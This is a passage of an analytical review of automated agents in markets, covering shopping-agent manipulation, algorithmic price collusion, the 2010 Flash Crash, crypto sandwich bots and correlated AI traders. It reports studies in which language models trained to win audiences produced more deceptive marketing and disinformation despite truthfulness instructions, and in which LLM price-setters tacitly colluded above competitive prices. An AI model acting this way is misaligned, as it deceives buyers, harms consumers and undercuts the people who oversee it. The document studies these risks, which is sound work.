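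These results suggest that a recommender can learn less about an individual agent than about a person, perhaps because many agents share the same models and remember little between sessions. They don't show that a shopping agent's choices reveal little about its user's taste, because Moltbook agents browse without a shopping task, while an agent buying a kettle may have detailed instructions from its user. The study's data also covered only where the agents posted and commented, not what they saw.

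In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) measured how lower-quality agent data affects a click model. They divided Moltbook agents using five signals, including reputation, a verified email address and a confirmed owner, and compared the top and bottom 40%. They then trained a $\theta_k \gamma_i$ model on the agents' upvotes, replacing a growing share of the top group's data with the bottom group's.

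When the bottom group supplied half the training data, the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, fell from 0.640 to 0.586. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the model lost nearly two fifths of its advantage over guessing.

This is direct evidence that the mix of agents in the training data matters, but it comes from 12 days on one network with no human users. It doesn't measure how much agents would degrade a recommender built for people, which both Moltbook studies infer.

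Removing agents' clicks from the data would protect recommendations for people, but it would also discard data on real purchases. As with A/B tests, one can't tell from the log alone whether a purchase reflects the user's preference or the model's. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that one likewise can't tell from a single post whether an agent acted on its own or followed a private instruction. Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose that agents send recommenders explicit goals and limits, and that platforms judge recommendations against these. This suits a specific request, such as a 1.5-litre kettle under 40 dollars, better than an open-ended one, such as a gift.

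### A platform and sellers that learn from the same agent

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market in which both the platform and the sellers learn from an agent's purchases. The collusion is "vertical" because the platform and the sellers are at different levels of the market, unlike rival sellers whose prices rise together. The platform and the sellers never communicate, but each can learn to exploit the same agent.

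Six sellers offer products with quality $q$ from 0.90 down to 0.20, at fixed prices $p$ from 0.49 down to 0.32. The agent buys one product in each of 20,000 rounds. As in the model that Allouah and colleagues fitted to their mock shop, a product's chance of being chosen is proportional to $e^{U_i}$, where the score is now

$$U_i = 0.15\,q_i - 0.30\,p_i + B_i$$

The last term, $B_i$, adds up the agent's biases:

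- The first position adds 1.30, the second and third add 0.90, and the last adds 0.15.
- A "Top Pick" badge adds 1.20, and a "Sponsored" label subtracts 0.35.
- A manipulated description adds up to 1.50 at the top of the list and about half as much in the middle.
- A decoy, an option placed there to make another product look better, adds 0.40 to that product.

The platform decides who gets the badge, whether to show a decoy and how to rank the products. It sorts them by the score

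$$(1-w)\,q_i + w\,\frac{b_i}{2}$$

where $b_i$ is the seller's bid for prominence (0, 1 or 2) and $w$ is the weight that the platform puts on bids. Each seller chooses its bid and how heavily to manipulate its description. Both sides use Q-learning, a method that tries actions and keeps a running estimate of how well each one pays.

The table shows average consumer surplus, the quality of the purchased product minus its price, over the last 8,000 rounds of 100 runs.

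| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The two separate effects add up to a fall of 17.4%, but surplus fell by 37.1% when both sides learned. Affonso attributes the remaining 19.7 percentage points to the strategies reinforcing each other. The platform decides which products get the favoured positions, and manipulated descriptions work best in those positions. The best product's share of sales fell from 60.6% to 35.6%, and the worst product's share rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

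### Why the ranking decides whether manipulation hurts

When only the sellers learn, the platform ranks by quality. If every seller then manipulates its description as much as possible, the best product gains the most because it is listed first. By the formula, its share of sales rises from about 61% to 71%, and average surplus rises from about 0.30 to 0.34, close to the simulated result.

Affonso offers a different explanation, that better products earn higher margins and so leave more money for improving descriptions. But manipulation is free in the model, so the extra money can't explain the difference.

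Affonso also fixed the weight on bids and let only the sellers learn. At weights of 0, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67, their learning raised consumer surplus by 7.1% to 9.0%. At a weight of 1, where quality has no influence on the ranking, surplus fell by 69.2%.

A little weight on quality was enough because bidding is expensive. A seller pays 0.30 per bid level on each sale, and its margin before bidding is only 0.27 to 0.34. At a weight of 0.67, the worst product could reach the top with a bid of 1 if nobody else bid, but its seller would lose 0.03 on every sale. Sellers therefore have little reason to bid, and when bids are equal, quality decides the order.

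At a weight of 1, sellers with equal bids are tied. Affonso attributes the sudden harm to low-quality sellers now being able to buy the top positions, but doing so would still lose them money. How the program orders tied sellers may matter more. If it put the worst product first, with every description fully manipulated and the badge still on the best product, the formula would give a fall of about 73%, close to the simulated 69.2%. Affonso tested no weights between 0.67 and 1, so the results don't show where the harm begins.

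### Weak points in the simulation

The platform-only result is hard to interpret because the platform earns money only from bids, and in this condition the sellers always bid zero. Its revenue was therefore zero whatever it did, which gave it no incentive to learn one ranking over another. Surplus could fall without any learned exploitation. Removing the badge from the best product, while still ranking by quality, would lower surplus to about 0.226, close to the simulated 0.222.

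This also weakens the claim about the extra 19.7 points, because that figure depends on the platform-only result. In another test, all the sellers made the same fixed bid, so the platform earned the same amount whoever won. Surplus still fell by 37.4%, slightly more than when both sides learned.

The simulated agent also barely responds to quality. With every bias removed, the formula gives the best product a 17% chance of being chosen and the worst 16%. Average surplus would be about 0.14, lower than the 0.191 that users got when the platform and sellers were exploiting the biased agent. The agent does well in the fair market because it follows a ranking that someone else has sorted by quality. Real agents may respond more to quality. The ones Allouah and colleagues tested favoured higher ratings, though the strength of that preference varied widely between models.

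Affonso based the sizes of the biases on earlier studies and calls the values conservative, but some of those studies tested people rather than AI agents. Halving the biases reduced the joint harm to 23.4%. Raising them by half made the interaction negative, meaning the platform and sellers together did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. The large bonus for top positions also looks doubtful for newer agents, given Wadi and Ma's results at higher reasoning effort and those of Magentic Marketplace, where agents chose evenly across search positions.

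Sales commissions also change the platform's incentives. The main simulation has no commission, but Affonso notes that real platforms typically take 10% to 30%. With a 10% commission, the joint harm fell to 14.3%, and with a 15% or 20% commission it was 10.0%.

The agent never adapts, and users can't leave a platform that serves them badly. When users ignored the agent half the time and picked the best product themselves, the joint harm was 15.1%. Real users can't always identify the best product, but they can return a bad one or switch to another agent. Affonso expects human shoppers and better agents to reduce the harm but not eliminate it.

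The simulation uses no data from a real platform, so its percentages aren't forecasts. But it makes it plausible that an agent's reliance on position can help its user under one ranking and hurt them under another. A shop could test this by randomly varying how much sponsorship counts in its ranking and comparing what agents buy.

### Models trained to win audiences

Affonso's sellers choose a level of manipulation from 0 to 3. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies what language models write when training rewards them for winning over a simulated audience. The experiments cover sales, elections and social media, and measure both success and harmful content.

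| Setting | Gain from training | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These harms appeared even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. The percentages are relative increases, so they don't show how common deception was. The simulated audiences may also reward different claims than real customers or shopping agents would.

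The sales result still suggests a risk for a marketplace where sellers train models on what agents buy. If false claims about noise or durability win sales, a ranking algorithm that counts only sales will move the falsely described kettles up the list. Returns and complaints could correct the ranking, but only after agents have bought the kettles.

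## Pricing algorithms that react to one another

An agent that ignores badges and sales talk still has to pay the listed price, which software often sets based on what other sellers charge. In 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that Amazon listed 15 used copies starting at $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

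Eisen watched the page and worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

At that rate, the price of a $40 book reaches $23.7 million in about 56 rounds, or eight weeks. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed, falling to $134.97.

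Each rule is harmless alone. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Against a rival with a fixed price of 40 dollars, profnath would have charged 39.93 dollars and bordeebook 50.82, and neither price would have changed again.

In general, if one seller charges $a$ times its rival's price and the rival charges $b$ times the first seller's, a starting price $p_0$ becomes

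$$p_n = p_0\,(ab)^n$$

after $n$ rounds. Prices run away if $ab$ is greater than 1 and sink towards zero if it is less. Two sellers who each charged 0.9983 times the other's price would halve their prices in about 204 rounds. A price floor or ceiling stops either spiral, but these two sellers had no effective ceiling. The two shops' sales forecasts described earlier had the same weakness, since each was stable only while the other stayed put.

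An agent with a budget would never buy a million-dollar textbook, but it would have a much harder time noticing that every shop was charging 10% too much.

### How learning algorithms keep prices high

Tacit collusion is a cartel-like outcome reached without agreement or communication. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning algorithms would reach it on their own.

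In one simulation, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In every period, both firms simultaneously choose one of 15 prices. If each firm chose the best reply to the other's price, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

Each firm uses Q-learning, like the platform and sellers in Affonso's simulation. Its algorithm keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much profit will follow from charging price $a$ in situation $s$. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After earning a profit $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, the algorithm updates a single entry:

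$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how fast new results replace old estimates, and $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts. At first the algorithm picks prices at random. The random choices become rarer over time, until it always picks the price with the highest estimate. The program contains no instruction to cooperate, but the algorithm can learn to respond to a price cut because $s$ contains the rival's last price.

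Calvano and colleagues measured the result by where the average profit $\pi$ fell between the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, $\Delta$ ranged from 70% to 90%. In the combination studied most closely, it averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions.

### The forced price cut

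High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a badly trained algorithm may have missed a profitable price cut. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until prices had settled, forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single period, and then let both return to the pricing strategies they had learned.

If both firms were charging 1.78 when one algorithm was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The first algorithm didn't go straight back to 1.78. In most cases, prices took five to seven periods to recover.

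The model's demand formula shows why the price cut is unprofitable. At 1.78, each firm earns 0.323 per period. A firm that drops to 1.60 while its rival stays at 1.78 earns 0.355, a gain of 0.032. If both then charge 1.54, it earns 0.250, which is 0.073 less than before the cut, so the first period of the price war wipes out more than twice the gain. The price war made undercutting unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

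Two further tests support this reading. Algorithms with no memory of past prices can't punish rivals, and they made only modest extra profits. Algorithms that gave little weight to future profits ($\delta = 0.35$) reached a $\Delta$ of 16%. Rounding the competitive price up to the next one on the list would account for 12% by itself.

### Slow learning and fragile settings

The most practical objection is that the algorithms learn very slowly. In the middle of the range of settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if each period lasts five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the algorithms settle, and that firms could train them in simulation first. When they paired trained algorithms with new partners, $\Delta$ dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original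 time. Training in advance helps, but the algorithms still have to learn to coordinate with each new rival. Slow learning matters less in financial markets, where millions of trades can happen within days.

Other critics doubt that the results are collusion at all. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarizes research in which too little exploration, or the learning rule itself, produced prices that only looked collusive. It also cites work that found the outcome depends on whether an algorithm also learns from prices it could have charged but didn't.

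Calvano and colleagues' results include evidence against the explanation that the algorithms simply failed to learn. In half of the sessions, neither algorithm could have earned more by changing its strategy against the other's, and the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2%. The price wars are also evidence against that explanation. But neither result shows that a differently designed algorithm would reach the same outcome.

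Changes to the market weakened the effect without removing it:

| Market | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| Two equal firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Large random swings in demand | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| A firm that enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

Each test changed one feature at a time. A real shop may face many rivals, shifting demand and unfamiliar software all at once.

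### Margins at German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices. German stations have to report price changes to a public body in real time, which lets drivers find cheap petrol but also lets each station's software see all its competitors' prices.

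No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain the method in a summary that shares the study's title:

1. They tracked four behaviours at each station: the number of price changes per day, the speed of its responses to competitors, and its responses to oil prices and to local weather.
2. For each behaviour, they found the week with the sharpest change.
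3. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other.

About 20% of stations passed this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, as one would expect if the method was detecting the new software.

Stations that adopt software may also differ in other ways, such as having better managers. To separate the software's effect from the effect of such differences, the study predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. It used the brand's share because headquarters may subsidize software for all its stations, regardless of conditions at any one of them. The study estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

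Assad and colleagues report that margins increased only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the pricing software, and Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have helped local monopolists too, so this pattern is good evidence that it weakened competition.

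In a 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, and then rose by 3.2 cents per litre. Stations in those markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The delay and the quick matching are both consistent with algorithms gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable.

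The study can't show what the software was doing internally, or whether competing stations had bought it from the same vendor. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or software firms.

### Higher prices from unequal speed

Prices can also rise without punishment or learning. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019), Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in the category. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them only early on Sunday mornings. The daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one for the same products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

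Suppose a fast shop and a slow shop both buy a kettle for 28 dollars. Each shop's sales depend on its own margin $m$ and its rival's margin $m'$:

$$q = 12 - m + 0.8\,m'$$

If both shops set prices at the same time, each charges 38 dollars, a margin of 10. If the slow shop instead sets its price on Sunday and the fast shop responds within the hour, the slow shop knows that a low price will win it few extra customers, because the fast shop will cut its own price too. The slow shop does better to set a high price and let the fast shop raise its price in response.

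| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | $38.00 | $38.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Unequal speed | $40.35 | $38.94 | 104 | 120 |

Both shops charge more for their kettles and earn more, although each is only doing what is best for itself. The fast shop looks like the more competitive one because its price is always lower.

Brown and MacKay fitted a fuller model to the allergy medicine data. It implied that algorithmic pricing raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with what they would have been if all the retailers had set prices simultaneously. These figures depend on the model, since nobody observed the same retailers without their algorithms.

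Unequal speeds may well persist, because in the model each firm profits from being faster or slower than its rivals. Vendors also charge more for faster software. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown noted that in March 2021 one company charged $249 a month for software that reacted within 90 seconds and $79 a month for hourly updates.

### Language models as price setters

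The objection about slow learning doesn't apply to language models, because they are trained before they start setting prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for the firms in Calvano and colleagues' market, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. In each of 300 periods, the models received up to 100 periods of past prices and their own notes from the period before. They couldn't communicate, and they weren't told the demand formula or that their competitor was a computer.

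Prices settled above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on seemingly harmless wording in the prompt. A version with the instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability" led to profits close to a monopoly's. Another version, with a statement that a lower price usually sells more units, led to an average price of 1.69 and a $\Delta$ of about 55%.

The models' notes suggested that they were setting prices to avoid price wars. To test this, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the simulations and replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Plans to avoid price wars therefore raise prices, but the effect in this test is too small to explain all of the increase.

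In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, using the prompt that had produced near-monopoly profits with GPT-4. The average price was 1.79 and $\Delta$ was about 43%. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level, but it earned less than GPT-4 had.

Lee tested cheap models from four companies, at their lowest reasoning setting, in a market with four firms, where undercutting is more tempting. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at the monopoly price of 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The table shows the results after 200 periods when all four firms used the same model.

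| Model | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | none |

In Calvano and colleagues' simulation, four Q-learning firms captured 56% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Claude and Gemini captured a larger share with a tiny fraction of the practice. The firms using GPT-5 nano lost profit, but buyers did not benefit, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level and customers stopped buying.

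Mixing models didn't reliably restore competition. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, while those that included Claude were less collusive than expected. Two firms using GPT-5 nano were enough to stop any market from settling. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini pulled prices up, and its rivals then charged a few cents less and took the customers.

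### What a buyer's agent can do about it

Shopping agents are usually advised to compare several shops, but every shop's price may be above the competitive price. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) gives the example of an allergy medicine that three large retailers sold at different prices. A buyer could mistake the lowest of the three for the competitive price. In the kettle example, an agent would buy from the fast shop and report a saving of 1.41 dollars, even though both shops would have charged 94 cents less than the fast shop's price if they had set prices at the same speed.

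An agent should still compare offers to find the best one available. To judge whether that offer is reasonable, it needs information from outside the group of sellers that watch each other. The 15 used copies of the fly book made it obvious that the prices of the two new copies were wrong. Price histories, close substitutes and a firm spending limit could serve the same purpose, although a slow, general rise in prices would also affect the histories and substitutes.

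More price-sensitive buyers wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If every agent bought the cheapest of several identical kettles, a small price cut could win the whole market, which should encourage undercutting, but a price war would also be more damaging. That is why $\Delta$ was still above 77% when Calvano and colleagues made the two products perfect substitutes.

Refusing to buy can lower a price only if the seller's algorithm takes sales into account. The buyer in the 100-day example could push the price down by waiting, and a Q-learning seller would also respond to lost profits. But profnath's and bordeebook's rules took only each other's price as input, so their prices could rise without any sales, and a boycott could not have lowered them.

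### Where the law draws the line

Lee (2026) notes that competition law generally requires an agreement between firms. Firms that agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the plan break existing law, but firms whose algorithms separately learn to avoid undercutting have made no agreement. Clark and Ershov (2023) wrote that adopting pricing software independently would not violate competition statutes in most jurisdictions.

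The harder cases involve competitors that use the same vendor. If the software collects data from all of them and recommends prices to each, it can act as the hub of a cartel whose members never speak to one another. By mid-2023, more than 20 lawsuits in the US had claimed that RealPage, which recommends rents, allowed landlords to coordinate on higher rents. Another suit made a similar claim against hotel operators in Las Vegas.

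The EU's central provision on collusion is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that stronger evidence of algorithmic collusion could justify requiring firms accused of prohibited conduct to prove that their algorithms hadn't contributed to it, and extending liability under Article 101 to the outside experts who supplied the software.

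US officials have also warned companies against pleading ignorance. Fish and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." In his view, a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. The speech sets an expectation for companies, but it doesn't make tacit collusion illegal.

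Calvano and colleagues propose that authorities obtain suspected algorithms and test them in a simulated copy of the market, which they cannot do with human managers. Forcing a price cut would be a natural test. Asking the model is less useful. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude, it answered that it would not.

Ordering a model not to collude may not work either. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied pairs of language models that chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. According to Lee's summary, a ban written into the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. In Lee's own results, the firm that led prices up was not the one that profited most, which is a further difficulty for any rule that assigns blame by conduct.

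## Trading algorithms and sudden market moves

The two booksellers changed their prices once a day, but trading programs can react to one another within thousandths of a second. They have also operated alongside one another for longer than most other automated optimizers have. Exchanges log every order, so investigators can reconstruct an accident almost second by second.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

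On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell to about 9% below its opening level, then recovered much of the loss within half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint reconstruction that September. It centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index.

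Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the market. By 2:30 pm in New York, standing orders to buy the E-Mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

1. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. In an earlier large sale, the company had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts.
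2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, took some of the contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300.
3. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of these to reduce their risk, and the price fell by about 3%. All this trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.
4. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holding. They were mostly passing the same contracts around. Standing orders to buy had shrunk to $58 million, and the price fell another 1.7%.
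5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

The program finished at about 2:51, selling into a rising market. Meanwhile, many firms' systems had stopped trading individual shares because prices were moving strangely. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, some at a cent and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

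The 9% rule treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. A simple model shows the problem. Suppose other business produces $B$ contracts of volume a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands $k$ times. Volume in minute $t$ is then

$$V_t = B + 0.09\,k\,V_{t-1}$$

If $k$ is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times $B$, and the program sells 1.8 times as fast as it would if its own sales added nothing to the volume. If $k$ is above 11, volume and selling grow without limit. The rule could have looked safe when tested on past data, because nobody in that data was reselling the program's contracts.

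Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) studied the E-Mini's records account by account. Of more than 15,000 accounts that traded that day, they classed 16 as high-frequency traders and found that their trading pattern didn't change when prices fell. These traders kept small holdings on ordinary days too, so they could not have absorbed a sale of this size. This is close to Manheim's fishing-fleet example of accidental steering.

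### The dispute over causes

CME, which runs the exchange, objected that the mutual fund company was legitimately hedging its investments and made more than half of its sales after the price had turned. The regulators' figures support the claim about timing, since the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the program mostly waited for buyers to accept its offers and so didn't push the price down.

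Five years later, US authorities blamed spoofing as well. A spoofer places orders it intends to cancel, so that other traders see more supply or demand than exists. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, used a program that kept large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. At times on 6 May, these made up more than a fifth of the visible sell orders. A trading program that estimates supply from the order book would have treated them as real.

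Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to home detention in 2020. His plea did not establish that he had caused the crash. According to the CFTC, he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin re-examined the data and thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. They blamed a fragile market combined with a badly executed large sale.

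That seems the best explanation. The big sale alone does not explain the crash, because a similar sale had gone through before without one. Nor does the presence of high-frequency traders, who were active every day. The spoofing may have made a thin market look worse, but nobody has shown that the crash would not have happened without it.

### Bots that trade around pending orders

Some cryptocurrency bots profit from real orders that haven't been carried out yet, whereas spoofers mislead other traders with fake ones. On Ethereum, a large public blockchain, a trade usually waits in a public queue before the network adds it to the next batch of transactions, called a block. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) describes bots that monitor this queue and try to influence the sequence of trades within the block.

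In a sandwich attack, a bot places one trade just before a user's pending purchase and another just after it. Many decentralized exchanges set prices with a pool of two assets. A simple version of this design keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 coins and 10,000 dollars, a user wants to spend 1,000 dollars on coins, and there are no fees.

| | User receives | Bot's profit |
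|---|---|---|
| No bot | 9.09 coins | |
| Bot first spends $1,000, then sells its coins after the user's purchase | 7.58 coins | $180 |
| Same attack, but the user refuses to accept fewer than 9 coins | 9.00 coins | $11 |

In the last row, the bot can spend only about 53 dollars before the user's trade would fail. The user's limit works like the conditional kettle order described earlier and prevents most of the loss. However, the bot can also see from the limit exactly how far it can push the price, so a user who sets a loose limit will probably get the worst price the limit allows.

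Hiding pending trades seems to work better. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) looked for sandwich attacks on networks built on top of Ethereum that keep pending trades private, and found no sustained or economically meaningful ones. More than 95% of the trades that a simple pattern search flagged failed a check on whether they made economic sense. Bots still send large numbers of speculative trades on such networks to probe for other opportunities, according to *There Will Be Spam*, and most of these trades gain nothing.

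Traders can also exploit bots that behave predictably. In *United States v. Peraire-Bueno*, prosecutors charged brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno with taking about $25 million from sandwich bots within seconds in April 2023. According to the indictment, the brothers offered trades as bait, expecting the bots to buy just before them and sell just after. The brothers had allegedly gained control over the order of trades in that block, and once the bots had bought, they replaced the bait with trades of their own, which left the bots with coins they couldn't resell. The defence argued that the brothers had simply outwitted predatory traders. The first trial ended in a hung jury in November 2025, and prosecutors then asked for a second.

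Shopping agents share a weakness with the bots in this case, however a court rules. If a bot always responds to the same signal in the same way, anyone who can produce that signal can control what it buys.

### Traders that learn

The programs described so far followed rules that people had written. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated speculators that learn by trial and error, much like the shop pricing algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' study. Each speculator has some information about what an asset is worth. If they all trade heavily on that information, the price quickly reaches the true value and the profit disappears, so they earn more if they all trade less aggressively. The algorithms learned to trade this way without communicating.

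The algorithms learned to trade with restraint in two ways. When prices were fairly free of random noise, a sudden move was a sign that one of them had traded too heavily, and the others responded with a spell of heavy trading that made the deviation unprofitable. When prices were noisier, this punishment was not possible, but a flaw in the learning produced the same restraint. An algorithm could give up on heavy trading after an unlucky loss, much as the greedy algorithm dropped the best kettle after a few unlucky visits. Overestimates get corrected because the algorithm keeps choosing that action and observing what it earns, so the errors that remain mostly make it too cautious.

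The second route is awkward for regulators because it involves no threat or punishment for them to find. It does the same harm as the first, because prices reflect less of what the speculators know.

Goldstein and Dou have since studied speculators that plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because prices have risen and sell because they have fallen. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits the underlying idea to De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann's earlier work on rational speculators, and derives a version for learning agents.

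This kind of manipulation can be profitable. Suppose a share is worth 100 dollars, and its price rises by a dollar for every 1,000 shares bought. Trend-chasers buy 1,000 shares for each dollar the price rose the day before.

- On day 1, speculators buy 5,000 shares, which takes the price from 100 to 105. They pay 102.50 on average.
- On day 2, the trend-chasers buy 5,000 shares and take the price to 110.
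- On day 3, the trend-chasers want another 5,000, and the speculators sell them theirs at 110.

The speculators make $37,500. The trend-chasers hold 10,000 shares that cost them between $105 and $110 each and are still worth $100. Coordination helps the speculators because if some of them had sold on day 2, the price would have risen less and fewer people would have bought on day 3.

Language models that trade can lose money in these market moves. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) changed the prompts of every AI trader in a simulated market to strengthen tendencies that had been more common during bubbles. The agents stopped anchoring on what the asset was worth, followed the trend, and produced larger bubbles. Prompts with the opposite emphasis made the market more efficient. The paper proposes such prompts as a policy tool, but no regulator writes the prompts of every trader in a real market,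 and giving them all the same instructions could introduce new errors that they all share. The agents also can't be relied on to learn from their losses, since *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that experience did not eliminate bubbles among language-model traders.

### Many traders on the same model

A trader can misjudge a share without much effect on the market if other traders make different mistakes. In a monoculture, many agents run on the same or similar models, so they err or react together. When shopping, for example, every copy of a model might pass over the same stapler. In financial markets, the shared reaction also changes the price that every agent sees next.

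Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each trader's action into a part that corrects the price towards its true value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between traders, the average over $N$ traders has variance

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

Adding traders reduces only part of the variance. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, so about half of the variance would remain no matter how many models took part.

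Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, whether or not the same company made both. The analysis treats the 21 pairs as independent observations although they come from only seven models, so its significance tests overstate the evidence for a general trend.

Agreement between models can make prices more accurate, but it can also mislead a whole market if one source is wrong. In a simulated market with one asset, Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with language models, and the price followed the true value more closely as the models' share grew. They then gave every agent eight false comments a round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. This was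 an extreme test, since the false comments were unanimous and appeared in every round.

### Automated wealth managers and joint selling

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) examines what happens when AI agents manage savings for millions of clients. Each simulated agent forms a view of 20 shares, picks a portfolio, runs a daily risk check and trades. Half the agents cut their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and about 30% halve theirs after a loss of more than 15%.

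These safety rules can feed on themselves. If each 1% fall triggers enough selling to cause a further fall of $\kappa$%, an initial fall of $\Delta p_0$ grows to

$$\Delta p_0\,(1 + \kappa + \kappa^2 + \dots) = \frac{\Delta p_0}{1-\kappa}$$

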